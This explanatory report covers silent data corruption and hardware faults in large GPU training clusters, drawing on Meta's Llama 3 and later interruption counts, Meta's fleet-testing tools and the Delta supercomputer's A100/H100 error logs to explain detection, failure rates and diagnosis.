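# Silent data corruption and hardware fault diagnosis in large GPU fleets

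## How GPUs fail and how operators notice

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that computer hardware produces without giving any error signal, so the program keeps using it. This matters for artificial intelligence because companies train and run large models on fleets of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and in a fleet of that size some device is nearly always failing. Most failures are obvious because a machine stops or an error appears in a log. A few are silent, and operators then have to find which of several thousand apparently healthy GPUs is producing wrong results.

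To diagnose faults, engineers read logs, run test programs and repeat a calculation on different machines to see whether the answers agree. Some of these steps need deep access to a machine that holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so developers have a reason to block that access. How much this limits their ability to diagnose faults depends on how GPUs fail and which signals reveal the failures.

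### The parts that break

An AI server usually holds four or eight GPUs and a host, which is an ordinary computer with its own processor, memory, disks and network cards. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes servers of both sizes in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

A GPU's arithmetic units add and multiply numbers. Some of them, the tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. Control logic assigns work to the units. Small, fast memories on the chip (registers and caches) hold the numbers the units will use next, and a much larger high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds everything else. Recent Nvidia GPUs also contain helper processors, including a GPU System Processor that takes over some tasks from the host. NVLink connects the GPUs within a server, PCI Express connects each GPU to the host,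 and network cards and switches connect the servers to each other.

Any of these can fail, and the damage depends a good deal on where the defect is. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates and injected one defect at a time. Defects in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of the output of the processor block they were in. Defects in the arithmetic units usually corrupted far fewer values, but most defects occur there because those units take up most of the chip's area.

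### Crashes, detected errors and silent errors

A fault that affects a program can end in three ways. In a crash, the program, the GPU or the whole server stops or hangs. In a detected unrecoverable error, the work also stops, but a hardware or software check has caught the fault and usually records it. In SDC, the program keeps running with corrupted data and nothing is logged. Many faults have none of these outcomes. The Open Compute Project, an industry body whose definitions Tung and colleagues follow, calls a fault benign if the output is right anyway and corrected if the hardware repairs the damage.

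Some hardware fits none of these categories because it keeps working, but more slowly. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, uses the usual term "gray failures" for these slowdowns, which waste time but don't make the results wrong.

In the simulation, Tung and colleagues counted about 25,000 cases of SDC and 28,000 detected errors and hangs. The team chose defects that its test programs could reach, so these are not field rates, but they suggest that a defect in a GPU's logic has a fair chance of escaping the built-in checks. Software checks would not have helped much either. Training programs commonly watch for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), two special values that tend to appear when a calculation has gone badly wrong, but these made up only 1.01 percent of the corrupted values. About half of all corrupted values were zeros where some other number belonged,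 and the rest looked like ordinary numbers.

Faults are either transient or permanent. A transient fault happens once, typically when a particle of radiation flips a bit. The chip is undamaged, so a second run gives the right answer and later tests find no fault. A permanent fault is physical damage or a flaw in the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent faults to three origins: defects that factory testing missed, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear.

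A permanent flaw may produce wrong answers only some of the time. In the simplest case, a wire sticks at 0 or 1 and corrupts every calculation in which the true value is different. In another case, a circuit has become slightly too slow and delivers its result late only at certain voltages, clock speeds or temperatures. Engineers call this an intermittent fault. It is hard to diagnose because a GPU can fail during a job and then pass every test the next day.

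Meta (2025) estimates that defects cause silent corruption in about one device per thousand, compared with about one per million for bit flips from radiation. Its engineers call any fault that comes and goes with load or heat "transient", a broader use of the term than that of Tyagi and colleagues. Below, "transient" has only the narrower meaning.

### What error-correcting codes catch

The main defence against flipped bits is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory can detect changes. A small version adds four check bits to four data bits. Suppose the data are 1011, which is eleven in binary.

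| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data | check |
| As stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 6 flips | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| Positions 3 and 6 flip | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |

Each check bit makes the number of ones in a group of positions even. Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; check bit 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7; check bit 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7; and check bit 8 covers the whole word.

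When bit 6 flips, the groups of check bits 2 and 4 become odd, while the group of check bit 1 stays even. Adding the labels of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error. The parity of the whole word also becomes odd, as it does after any single flip. The memory then flips bit 6 back without alerting the program.

Now let positions 3 and 6 both flip. Checks 1 and 4 fail, and their sum points to position 5, which is fine. But the word as a whole still has an even number of ones, and that cannot happen after one flip. The memory can therefore tell that two bits are wrong without being able to tell which two. It reports an uncorrectable error, and the program has to stop. (Three flips can pass for one, in which case the "correction" makes matters worse and the error is silent. This is rare.)

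Real memories apply the same idea to longer words, commonly with 8 check bits for 64 bits of data. Cui and colleagues report that both the caches and the main memory of Delta's GPUs have this kind of protection. NVLink protects data in transit with a checksum, a short value computed from the data. The sender attaches the checksum to the packet and resends the packet if the checksum does not match the data on arrival.

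None of this helps with a wrong multiplication. Suppose a GPU computes 3 × 3. The correct answer is nine, or 1001 in binary, but the multiplier's wire for the third bit from the left is stuck at 1, so it produces 1011, which is eleven. The memory receives eleven, computes check bits for it, and stores exactly the word in the table's "As stored" row. Every later check passes because the code guarantees only that memory returns what it received, not that the multiplier's result was correct.

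A general way to check the multiplication is to repeat it on other hardware and compare the results. Tung and colleagues put the total computation at twice the original for detection and three times for correction, which needs a third result to show which of the first two was right. Operators are reluctant to add that much work to a training run that already occupies thousands of GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from a large ByteDance production cluster and found that standard ECC and temperature protections missed the bit flips in the GPUs' logic.

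### Xid messages

When something does catch a fault on an Nvidia GPU, the usual trace is an Xid message. Nvidia defines it as an error report from its driver, the software through which the host controls the GPU, which the driver prints to the operating system's log. Each kind of error has a number, and the meaning of a number stays the same from one driver version to the next. Nvidia's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog*, the current guide to the codes, gives this sample:

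`NVRM: Xid (PCI:0000:5a:00): 79, GPU has fallen off the bus.`

The part in brackets identifies the GPU, and 79 is the code. The table below shows four common codes. The responses come from Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*, and some of the fuller descriptions come from an older Nvidia list, *Xid Errors*.

| Xid | Meaning | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | The GPU found a memory error that ECC could not correct | Let other work on the server finish and reset the GPU; run deeper diagnostics if no memory-repair message follows |
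| 74 | A connection to another GPU or to a switch has a problem | Decode the details in the message and, for some of them, check the physical connection |
| 79 | The driver can no longer reach the GPU through PCI Express | Take the server out of service and report the fault |
| 94 | An uncorrectable memory error affected only one program | Restart that program and reset the GPU when convenient |

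A related code, 95, means the memory error was not confined to one program, so operators need to reset the GPU or reboot the machine before work resumes.

An Xid alone often doesn't show whether an error came from the hardware, Nvidia's own software or a bug in the user's program. Xid 13, for example, usually means that a program has read past the end of its data, so Cui and colleagues left it out of their study of hardware. A healthy GPU can also log an error, such as Xid 74 when a neighbouring GPU dies and the link between them goes down. And a command corrupted on its way to the GPU can cause almost any error. The current catalogue therefore includes rules for reading combinations of codes and a request that users keep the surrounding log entries.

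The larger limitation is that an Xid appears only when some check has failed. A multiplier that returns eleven for three times three may fail no check, and operators then learn about the faulty device indirectly, if at all. The training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts) jumps for no apparent reason, a NaN appears and spreads, or two runs of the same calculation disagree. Meta warns that small errors in training can take weeks or months to show any effect.

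### From one GPU to a whole job

Fault rates look harmless for a single device. The convenient unit is the GPU-hour, one GPU running for one hour. If each GPU fails at a rate of *r* per GPU-hour, and a job on *N* GPUs stops whenever any one of them fails, then

mean time between failures of the job = 1 / (*N* × *r*).

A hypothetical GPU that fails once in 50,000 hours, or 20 times per million GPU-hours, would run for an average of 5.7 years between failures, longer than many owners would keep it. A job on 10,000 such GPUs would fail every 5 hours on average. The chance that the job runs for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*Nrt*), where *N* is the number of GPUs and *r* is the failure rate per GPU-hour. For a full day, that chance is under 1 percent, and operators should expect about 144 interruptions in a 30-day month.

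The formula assumes that failures are independent and occur at a steady rate, which is not quite true. A broken switch takes many GPUs down together, and new and old chips fail more often than those in between. The formula is still a decent guide. *MCCL* repeats an estimate that, if each network link lasted 5 years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would see its first job failure in less than half an hour. The formula gives 26 minutes for 100,000 links.

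It also works in reverse, so reports that count failures differently can be converted to a common unit. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) gives a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta, or one failure per 8,100 GPU-hours (about 124 per million). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer GPUs, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours (about 26 per million). The first figure measures job interruptions, the second counts events across a cluster, and the hardware differs, so the nearly fivefold gap does not show which site is more reliable. At either rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would stop several times a day.

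This conversion is hard to make for silent errors. Meta's figure of one in a thousand is the share of devices with a defect that can corrupt results. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Dimitris Gizopoulos, a professor of computer architecture at the University of Athens, objects to treating it as a rate of events. The figure doesn't measure how often those chips corrupt results, which depends on whether a program uses the damaged circuit while the defect is active. He thinks talk of a huge "blast radius" exaggerates a real problem.

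If one GPU in a thousand is defective and the defects are spread at random, a server with eight GPUs has a 0.8 percent chance of containing at least one defective GPU. A job on 1,000 GPUs has a 63 percent chance of using at least one, and a job on 16,384 GPUs would use about 16 on average. At that scale, the operator can more or less assume that some GPUs are defective, but may not know whether they are doing any harm.

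A few faulty GPUs can do disproportionate harm during training because the machines combine their results. Commonly, each GPU or group of GPUs processes its own batch of examples and computes gradients, numbers that indicate how each weight should change. The machines then average their gradients and all apply the same update, repeating this process many thousands of times. If one GPU stops, it holds up all the others, but if it computes a wrong gradient, the error can enter the average undetected and affect the update that every machine applies.

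In a common 32-bit format, flipping a single exponent bit can turn 3 into 196,608. If 1,000 GPUs each compute 3 for the same gradient and one copy is corrupted this way, the average that every GPU receives is about 200. Most flips have much smaller effects. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, the exponent bits were the least likely to change, and training software often limits the size of gradients.

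Training may tolerate small errors, partly because averaging over many machines dilutes them. Tyagi and colleagues accept this for occasional transient faults but doubt it for permanent ones, where the same GPU can add a similar error at every step. They also distinguish errors in activations, which are intermediate values the model uses once and then discards, from errors in weight gradients, which enter the weights and stay there.

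After a crash, operators reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, and lose the work done since. Reloading may not fix a silent error, because the checkpoint may already contain corrupted data, and the faulty GPU rejoins the job on restart if nobody has found it.

### Where the weights sit

While a model runs, its weights sit in HBM. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so each GPU holds part of it and constantly copies numbers from HBM through the caches to the arithmetic units. During training, HBM also holds the gradients. The host's memory and disks hold further copies when a program loads the model or saves a checkpoint. ECC protects this data from flipped bits but does not stop anyone from reading it. A tool that reads a temperature or an error count does not need access to the weights, but some diagnostic methods involve more access to memory or to the chip's internals.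 For a program that crashes, *GPU Node Triage* recommends gathering as much data as possible and attaching a debugger, which can read the running program's memory. Google Cloud's *Genera un informe de errores de NVIDIA para las GPU Blackwell*, a support page on error reports for a recent generation of GPUs, describes internal register values and raw diagnostic data from the firmware as essential for diagnosing some faults. Such registers mostly hold settings and status, so a list of their values is far from a copy of the model. Still, whoever collects this data usually has administrator rights on the host and is reading the internals of a chip whose memory holds the weights.

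## Meta: the Llama 3 run and fleet-wide testing for silent errors

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists everything that interrupted the job over 54 days, in enough detail to calculate a rate for silent errors. Meta has since trained on larger clusters, but people still quote the failure figures from this run, sometimes incorrectly.

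### Fifty-four days of Llama 3

The job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of those stops, for firmware upgrades or for changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected, and the table gives their causes. The last column uses the common unit, based on a total of about 21.2 million GPU-hours (16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or 1,296 hours).

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 | Per million GPU-hours |
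|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% | 6.97 |
| HBM | 72 | 17.2% | 3.39 |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% | 2.54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% | 1.65 |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% | 1.51 |
| Small memories on the GPU chip | 19 | 4.5% | 0.89 |
| GPU System Processor | 17 | 4.1% | 0.80 |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% | 0.33 |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% | 0.33 |
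| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| GPU cooling contact or sensor | 6 | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| Seven others (disks, power supplies, CPUs and so on) | 16 | 3.8% | 0.75 |
| All | 419 | 100% | 19.7 |

The percentages in this section are calculated from Meta's counts because one of the percentages Meta printed doesn't match its count. The paper attributes 30.1 percent of unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The error is probably in the percentage, since the counts add up to 419 and every other percentage matches its count. It also affects Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions. The counts give 268 of 419, or 64 percent.

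The Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 1,296 hours, or one every 2.78 hours, including planned ones. The 419 unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours on average. Meta attributes about 78 percent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which is one every four hours. People often misreport the 2.78-hour figure as the interval between hardware failures, and *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs going through interruptions, gives 2.7 hours as the mean time to failure. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* has the interval between unexpected interruptions about right but describes all 419 as component failures, when 54 were software bugs.

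*TrainMover* cites its Llama 3 figure alongside the 7.9 hours between failures that Kokolis and colleagues found for 1,024-GPU jobs on Meta's research clusters. Llama 3 used sixteen times as many GPUs but failed only about two and a half times as often. The research jobs failed six times as often per GPU-hour. Their rate would have predicted a Llama 3 failure every half hour, so a rate from one cluster can be a poor guide to another, even within the same company.

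Only three of the stops needed significant manual work, and the job spent more than 90 percent of the 54 days on useful training. A "flight recorder" in the communication software logged each exchange between GPUs and saved the log when an exchange timed out, so engineers could diagnose many hangs while the machines kept working. Engineers needed such a tool because a broken NVLink connection often gave no clear error code and left a program on the GPU waiting for data that never came.

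The six interruptions attributed to silent data corruption (SDC) in 21.2 million GPU-hours work out to 0.28 per million GPU-hours, or one every nine days on this cluster. With so few events, the count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6 per million. A bigger problem is that it includes only cases that stopped the job and that someone then attributed to SDC. Meta classes SDC among its "suspected" hardware issues, and the paper's account of reliability does not explain how the team recognised it. A GPU that made gradients slightly wrong for weeks without stopping the job would not appear in the table. The rate of all silent errors, including unnoticed ones, could therefore be much higher than 0.28 per million.

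### A newer run on 32,000 GPUs

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Meta. Its table reports 678 unexpected interruptions of a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is 12 interruptions per million GPU-hours, compared with 19.7 for Llama 3.

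| Cause | Llama 3, per million GPU-hours | Newer job, per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (newer job: "faulty GPU compute") | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| HBM | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| SDC (newer job: SDC and other numerical errors) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All unexpected interruptions | 19.7 | 12.0 |

Faulty GPU arithmetic used to be the top cause and is now fourth. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop to work on specific failure modes and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". HBM is now first, although on these numbers its failure rate also fell, just more slowly than that of faulty GPUs. Faults in devices attached through PCI Express, negligible before, rose to second with 122 interruptions.

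The same paper gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. That is 33 failures per million GPU-hours, nearly three times the rate of the smaller job, and the paper does not explain the difference. Because a restart takes up to 10 minutes, such a job would train for only 44 percent of the time. Meta divides the GPUs into groups and restarts only the group with the fault while the others continue, which raised the figure to 80 percent.

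Numerical errors caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. This category is wider than Llama 3's because it also includes jobs that stopped on a NaN, which may explain why the rate appears to have doubled. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven hosts, an average of about five per host. Finding a root cause took from several hours to several days. Automation handled most other faults, but numerical errors often needed human intervention.

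In one case, 32 consecutive weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to values above 10 million. They all belonged to a single "expert", one of the parallel sub-networks in a layer of the model. To find the faulty server, the engineers had to look at the weights' values and know which server held each one. They then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

### Fleetscanner, Ripple and Hardware Sentinel

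Meta began looking for silent errors in its ordinary servers well before Llama 3, and most of its published results concern those servers' processors (CPUs). In one case, a CPU computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, and rows went missing from a database as a result. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) explains why a single test on arrival does not catch such chips. A faulty CPU may multiply 3 by 5 correctly but 3 by 4 incorrectly, so the test has to use numbers that trigger the error. The error may also appear only at some voltages, clock speeds or temperatures. Chips also wear out. Meta ran the same calculation on one device every day, and it failed after six months.

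Meta therefore tests machines throughout their lives. Its first tool, Fleetscanner, runs on servers that have been drained, meaning their work has been moved elsewhere, before an upgrade, a repair or a change of role. Fleetscanner picks tests to suit the type of machine and the time available, runs them for about a minute on average, and compares the outputs with known correct answers. Machines that fail are quarantined for closer study, and the rest return to service. Testing during planned downtime takes little time away from production work, but a machine can corrupt data for months before its next maintenance.

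Ripple runs tests lasting a few hundred milliseconds at most on servers that are doing their normal work. Meta had to measure how much the tests slowed each kind of workload and scale the tests accordingly. Testing on working servers let Meta test far more often, with about 2.5 billion tests a month compared with 68 million in Fleetscanner's whole lifetime up to 2022. Ripple also catches some faults that long tests miss, because those faults appear only when the processor keeps switching between test instructions and ordinary work.

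For one family of CPU defects, Dixit and colleagues compared what the two tools found:

- 70 percent of the faults were within reach of both. Ripple found these within 15 days, while Fleetscanner took about six months.
- 23 percent came to light only through Fleetscanner.
- 7 percent came to light only through Ripple.

This is the source of the claim that in-production tests find 70 percent of faults within 15 days. The three groups add up to 100 percent because the total is the faults that at least one tool detected. Fleetscanner's coverage of 93 percent and Ripple's of 77 percent are therefore not recall in the strict sense, since a defect that escaped both tools is missing from the sum. (In a post about the same results, Meta writes that only Fleetscanner can detect the last 30 percent. The post's own table splits that 30 percent into 23 and 7.)

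Both tools have become faster since. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Athens and Meta, puts a full pass over the fleet at about 60 days for Fleetscanner and 7 days for Ripple. Fleetscanner's longer tests still cover more families of defects, about 30 compared with Ripple's 5.

| Method | State of the machine | Length of a test | Coverage time in 2022 | Coverage time in 2025 |
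|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleetscanner | Idle, during maintenance | Minutes | 5 to 6 months | 45 to 60 days |
| Ripple | Working | Milliseconds to seconds | 15 days for 70% of faults | About 7 days |
| Hardware Sentinel | Working | No test | Not published | Not published |

Hardware Sentinel, the newest of the three, analyses exceptions instead of running tests. Exceptions are the signals a processor raises when a program attempts something impossible, such as reading memory that does not exist. A software bug tends to crash the same program on many machines, while a defective core (one of the processors on a CPU chip) tends to crash different programs on one machine. If the failures cluster on a single core, Hardware Sentinel flags that core as a likely source of silent errors too.

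According to Meta, it outperforms testing by 41 percent across chip designs, applications and data centres. The company does not define the measure, so the figure may or may not mean that it finds 41 percent more faulty machines. It is plausible that it outperforms testing, though. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives an example in which tests before deployment found 12 percent of the defective machines and tests afterwards found 29 percent. More than half were left to be found in some other way.

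The approach depends on defects that also cause crashes, which makes it less suited to GPUs. Chatzopoulos and colleagues simulated defects in CPU arithmetic circuits. Defects in the simple integer adders mostly crashed the program, because programs use these adders to compute memory addresses and determine which instructions run next. Silent errors were several orders of magnitude more common with defects in the vector units, which process many numbers at once. A GPU running a language model mostly does this vector-style arithmetic, and ByteDance had weak results with Hardware Sentinel on GPUs.

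Testing still has support at Meta too. *PinDrop* (Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) argues for continuous testing with many complex programs, according to a summary in *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on detecting defective CPUs.

### What "one in a thousand" counts

In a July 2025 post, Meta wrote that, with "increased silicon density in accelerators", silent corruptions now occur at about one fault per thousand devices. Although that sentence is about AI chips, the post contains no separate count for GPUs or any other AI chip. Dixit and colleagues had already given the same rate in 2022, citing earlier work on Meta's general-purpose servers.

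Chatzopoulos and colleagues show what lies behind the number. Over six years, Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of devices that produce silent errors. A device counts as faulty if it corrupts a result even once, in a test or in production. The share has therefore built up over years of testing. Turning it into a rate of events takes two further quantities:

corruptions per hour in a fleet = number of cores × share of cores that are defective × corruptions per hour on a defective core.

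The figure of one in a thousand is only a rough estimate of the middle term because it counts whole chips. Chatzopoulos and colleagues estimated the last term by simulation but published only relative values, partly because Meta's exact defect rates are confidential.

If each of the seven bad hosts in the 32,000-GPU job contained one bad GPU, about one GPU in 4,600 was at fault, well below one in a thousand. The higher figure could still be right, because Meta had been removing misbehaving GPUs all along, and the seven would not include a defective GPU that never visibly disturbed the training. If one in a thousand is roughly right for GPUs, this rough comparison suggests that only a small minority of defective GPUs silently disrupt a run.

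### Finding the bad machine in a training cluster

Meta starts looking for faults before a training job begins. In *Resilient AI*, a talk he gave as a vice-president of engineering at Meta, Rabinovitsj describes "pre-flight" checks on hosts that the scheduler has reserved but not yet started using. The software confirms that every GPU is visible, resets or replaces faulty ones, tests communication and runs a short training workload known to work.

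If a NaN appears later, Meta can use what it calls reductive triage. Engineers rerun a few training steps on half of the machines, check whether the NaN returns, and keep halving the suspect group. Isolating one server in a cluster of 2,048 would take 11 rounds, provided the fault shows up every time. With an intermittent fault, the search can end at a healthy machine. The servers cannot do their normal work during the search.

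Salpekar and colleagues describe a more exact test, deterministic training, which runs on one host at a time outside the main job. The host trains on fixed data for a fixed number of steps, and engineers compare the resulting checkpoint with those from other runs. Healthy GPUs do not normally produce bit-identical results, because the order in which parallel units add numbers affects the rounding. Meta therefore turns off flash attention, a fast method for part of the calculation, and restricts Nvidia's neural-network library to repeatable routines. Any remaining difference suggests a hardware fault. However, the host is no longer running quite the same program as the real job, so the test might miss a defect in a circuit that only the faster routines use. Passing the test is also little evidence that the host would compute correctly on other data.

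Meta also checks for errors during live training by repeating randomly chosen steps on spare "shadow" machines. It stops the job if the results differ, so engineers need to investigate only the machines that produced the mismatch. This method requires large changes to the training software and a lot of extra hardware and data traffic.

Hangs are much easier to diagnose. A separate tool collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies the machine that the others are waiting for, with no effect on training speed. When Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 faults that made jobs hang, the tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. It can't detect a GPU that returns wrong numbers on time, because the other machines don't have to wait for it.

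Meta's GPU Cluster Monitoring (*GCM*) software, released in 2026, has much the same limit. Such monitoring is good at revealing a missing GPU or a rising count of memory errors, but not a silent error. GCM collects GPU readings in a loop and runs health checks throughout each job, and some of the checks call Nvidia's command-line tools. Meta uses it for research work across hundreds of thousands of GPUs. On the research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, checks ran every five minutes and were tied to Slurm, the program that assigns jobs to machines.

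Although Meta owns these machines and can install what it likes on them, Rabinovitsj asked the industry for better access to diagnostic tools. His list included diagnostic interfaces, hardware counters, silent-error detection and standard formats for data dumps.

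## The Delta supercomputer: logged errors on A100 and H100 GPUs

Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, runs a more ordinary mix of science and machine learning than the jobs in Meta's tables, which were the company's largest. It serves universities across the United States. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that Delta's Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs logged and checked which ones ended a user's job. Their paper, *Story of Two GPUs*, is the final version of the Delta study cited earlier, and its GPU counts differ from those in earlier versions.

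### From log lines to errors

The A100 error logs cover 448 GPUs for 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025 (9.6 million GPU-hours). The logs for the newer H100 cover 608 GPUs for 146 days from October 2024 (2.1 million GPU-hours). Both groups ran at similar temperatures and did similar work, though the A100s were somewhat busier. Each H100 is part of a GH200 module that also contains an Nvidia CPU, so H100s sold separately may fail differently.

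A malfunctioning GPU can log the same message repeatedly, so counting raw log lines would overstate the number of errors. The researchers searched the system logs for Xid messages and merged identical messages from the same GPU if each came within five seconds of the previous one. Messages at 0, 4, 8 and 20 seconds would count as two errors. A shorter window left more duplicates, and a longer one barely changed the totals.

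Single-bit errors are missing from the record because ECC corrects them without logging them. The team also left out Xid 43, which, like Xid 13, is usually caused by an error in the user's program.

### Better hardware, worse memory

The paper gives most intervals per server. The table below gives them per GPU, calculated as total GPU-hours divided by the number of errors. "Uncorrectable" includes repeated single-bit errors at the same memory address, which the driver treats much like a double-bit error.

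| Error (Xid) | A100 errors | A100 hours between errors | H100 errors | H100 hours between errors | Per million GPU-hours, A100 / H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page fault (31) | 8,863 | 1,090 | 1,737 | 1,230 | 921 / 815 |
| GPU System Processor (119, 120) | 3,857 | 2,500 | 3 | 710,000 | 401 / 1.4 |
| NVLink (74) | 1,922 | 5,000 | 0 | – | 200 / 0 |
| Link to the power-management unit (122, 123) | 77 | 125,000 | 0 | – | 8.0 / 0 |
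| GPU lost from the bus (79) | 10 | 962,000 | 0 | – | 1.0 / 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory error (inferred from 63, 64) | 34 | 283,000 | 24 | 88,800 | 3.5 / 11.3 |
| Double-bit errors among these (48) | 1 | 9.6 million | 17 | 125,000 | 0.1 / 8.0 |
| Contained memory error (94) | 13 | 740,000 | 14 | 152,000 | 1.4 / 6.6 |
| Uncontained memory error (95) | 11 | 875,000 | 19 | 112,000 | 1.1 / 8.9 |

Page faults make up 60 percent of the errors on the A100s and 95 percent on the H100s. They occur when a program tries to access a memory address that the GPU cannot resolve, and NVIDIA attributes them mostly to bugs in applications. Page faults occurred at similar rates on the two GPUs, which fits that explanation because the users and their programs were similar.

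The other hardware improved a great deal. At the A100's rates, the H100s would have logged about 850 errors from the GPU System Processor and 425 from NVLink, but they logged only three from the processor and none from NVLink. No H100s were lost either, but this is weaker evidence of improvement because only about two losses would be expected at the A100 rate in so short a record.

Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement on the H100s to closer integration with the CPU and better driver software. They say a change in how NVLink errors are logged may also have contributed. The A100 record begins two years earlier and includes older drivers, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the chip. On the A100s, Delta's engineers associated System Processor errors with heavy machine-learning benchmarks. Amazon has advised customers to turn that processor off to improve stability.

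An H100 averaged 88,768 hours between uncorrectable memory errors, while an A100 averaged 3.2 times as long. Most of the gap comes from capacity, as each H100 has 96 GB of HBM and each of these A100s has 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the interval was only about a quarter shorter on the H100, at 8.5 million hours compared with 11.3 million on the A100. The researchers suggest that lower signalling voltages make bits easier to flip and that having more memory stacks makes heat harder to remove, but they did not test either idea.

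With only 34 and 24 errors, the difference per gigabyte could easily be chance. The difference per GPU is too large for that if the errors were independent, but they may not have been. The two H100 memory errors that the paper describes in detail happened on the same server, five days apart. Meta's experience is at least consistent with Delta's. In the newer job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, HBM caused 22.9 percent of interruptions, more than anything else.

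Delta's A100s also had unusually few double-bit memory errors, which makes its H100s look worse by comparison. In *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared Delta with Polaris and Perlmutter, two A100 supercomputers at US national laboratories. Polaris had over 2,500 times as many double-bit errors per GPU as Delta, but 98 percent of Polaris's errors occurred on a single day. The gap is much smaller when each rise in a GPU's error count is treated as one event: 3.0 events per million GPU-hours on Polaris, 1.7 on Perlmutter and 0.3 on Delta, whose figure includes some A40s. Delta's H100s had 77 times the double-bit error rate of its A100s, but only about three to five times the rate of the A100s elsewhere.

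On Perlmutter, 29 of the 35 GPUs with double-bit errors also had single-bit errors, often on the same day, so corrected single-bit errors can be a warning. Temperature, power draw and utilisation correlated only weakly with memory errors. The affected GPUs changed over time, and a GPU with a history of errors was not necessarily the next to fail.

### How a GPU repairs its memory

The A100 introduced a way to survive memory errors that would have disrupted all the work on an older GPU. NVIDIA (2022) describes the sequence, which is the same on the H100:

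1. ECC corrects a single flipped bit, and the program carries on.
2. If ECC cannot correct the error, the GPU tries to stop the bad data from spreading, and the driver ends the program that was using it. Other programs on the GPU continue. The driver logs Xid 94 if this containment works and Xid 95 if it fails.
3. The driver marks the damaged page (a block of memory) as unusable. The GPU can keep working with slightly less memory.
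4. The driver records that a spare row should replace the damaged row of memory cells, and logs Xid 63. The hardware makes the switch at the next reset, permanently, and the page returns to use.
5. If the GPU cannot replace the row, the driver logs Xid 64 and a failure flag goes up. Nvidia's field diagnostic, a test program, then checks whether the GPU qualifies for return to the manufacturer.

On Delta's H100s, 59 percent of uncorrectable errors led to a successful row replacement. In another 33 percent, the replacement failed but containment worked. Cui and colleagues add these together and conclude that the GPU remained usable after 92 percent of the errors, with containment failing in the other 8 percent. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their counts of 19 uncontained errors and 14 contained ones. Faults outside HBM may partly explain the discrepancy, since NVIDIA calls ECC memory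 errors only "one possible cause" of these messages.

The eight failed row replacements all occurred on H100s, early in the record. A shortage of spare rows can hardly have caused them, since each H100 allows up to 512 replacements and all 608 together logged only 16 successful ones. The researchers do blame a shortage, because the H100 has the same limit as the A100 but 2.4 times the memory. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a replacement also fails if eight rows in the same bank (a subdivision of the memory) have already been replaced, or if a row that was replaced once goes bad again. Either could happen on a GPU with hundreds of spare rows left. A few bad spots on one or two GPUs would explain the failures at least as well, and Delta did replace two H100s for memory faults during the period. It replaced four A100s in 895 days, all because they would not start.

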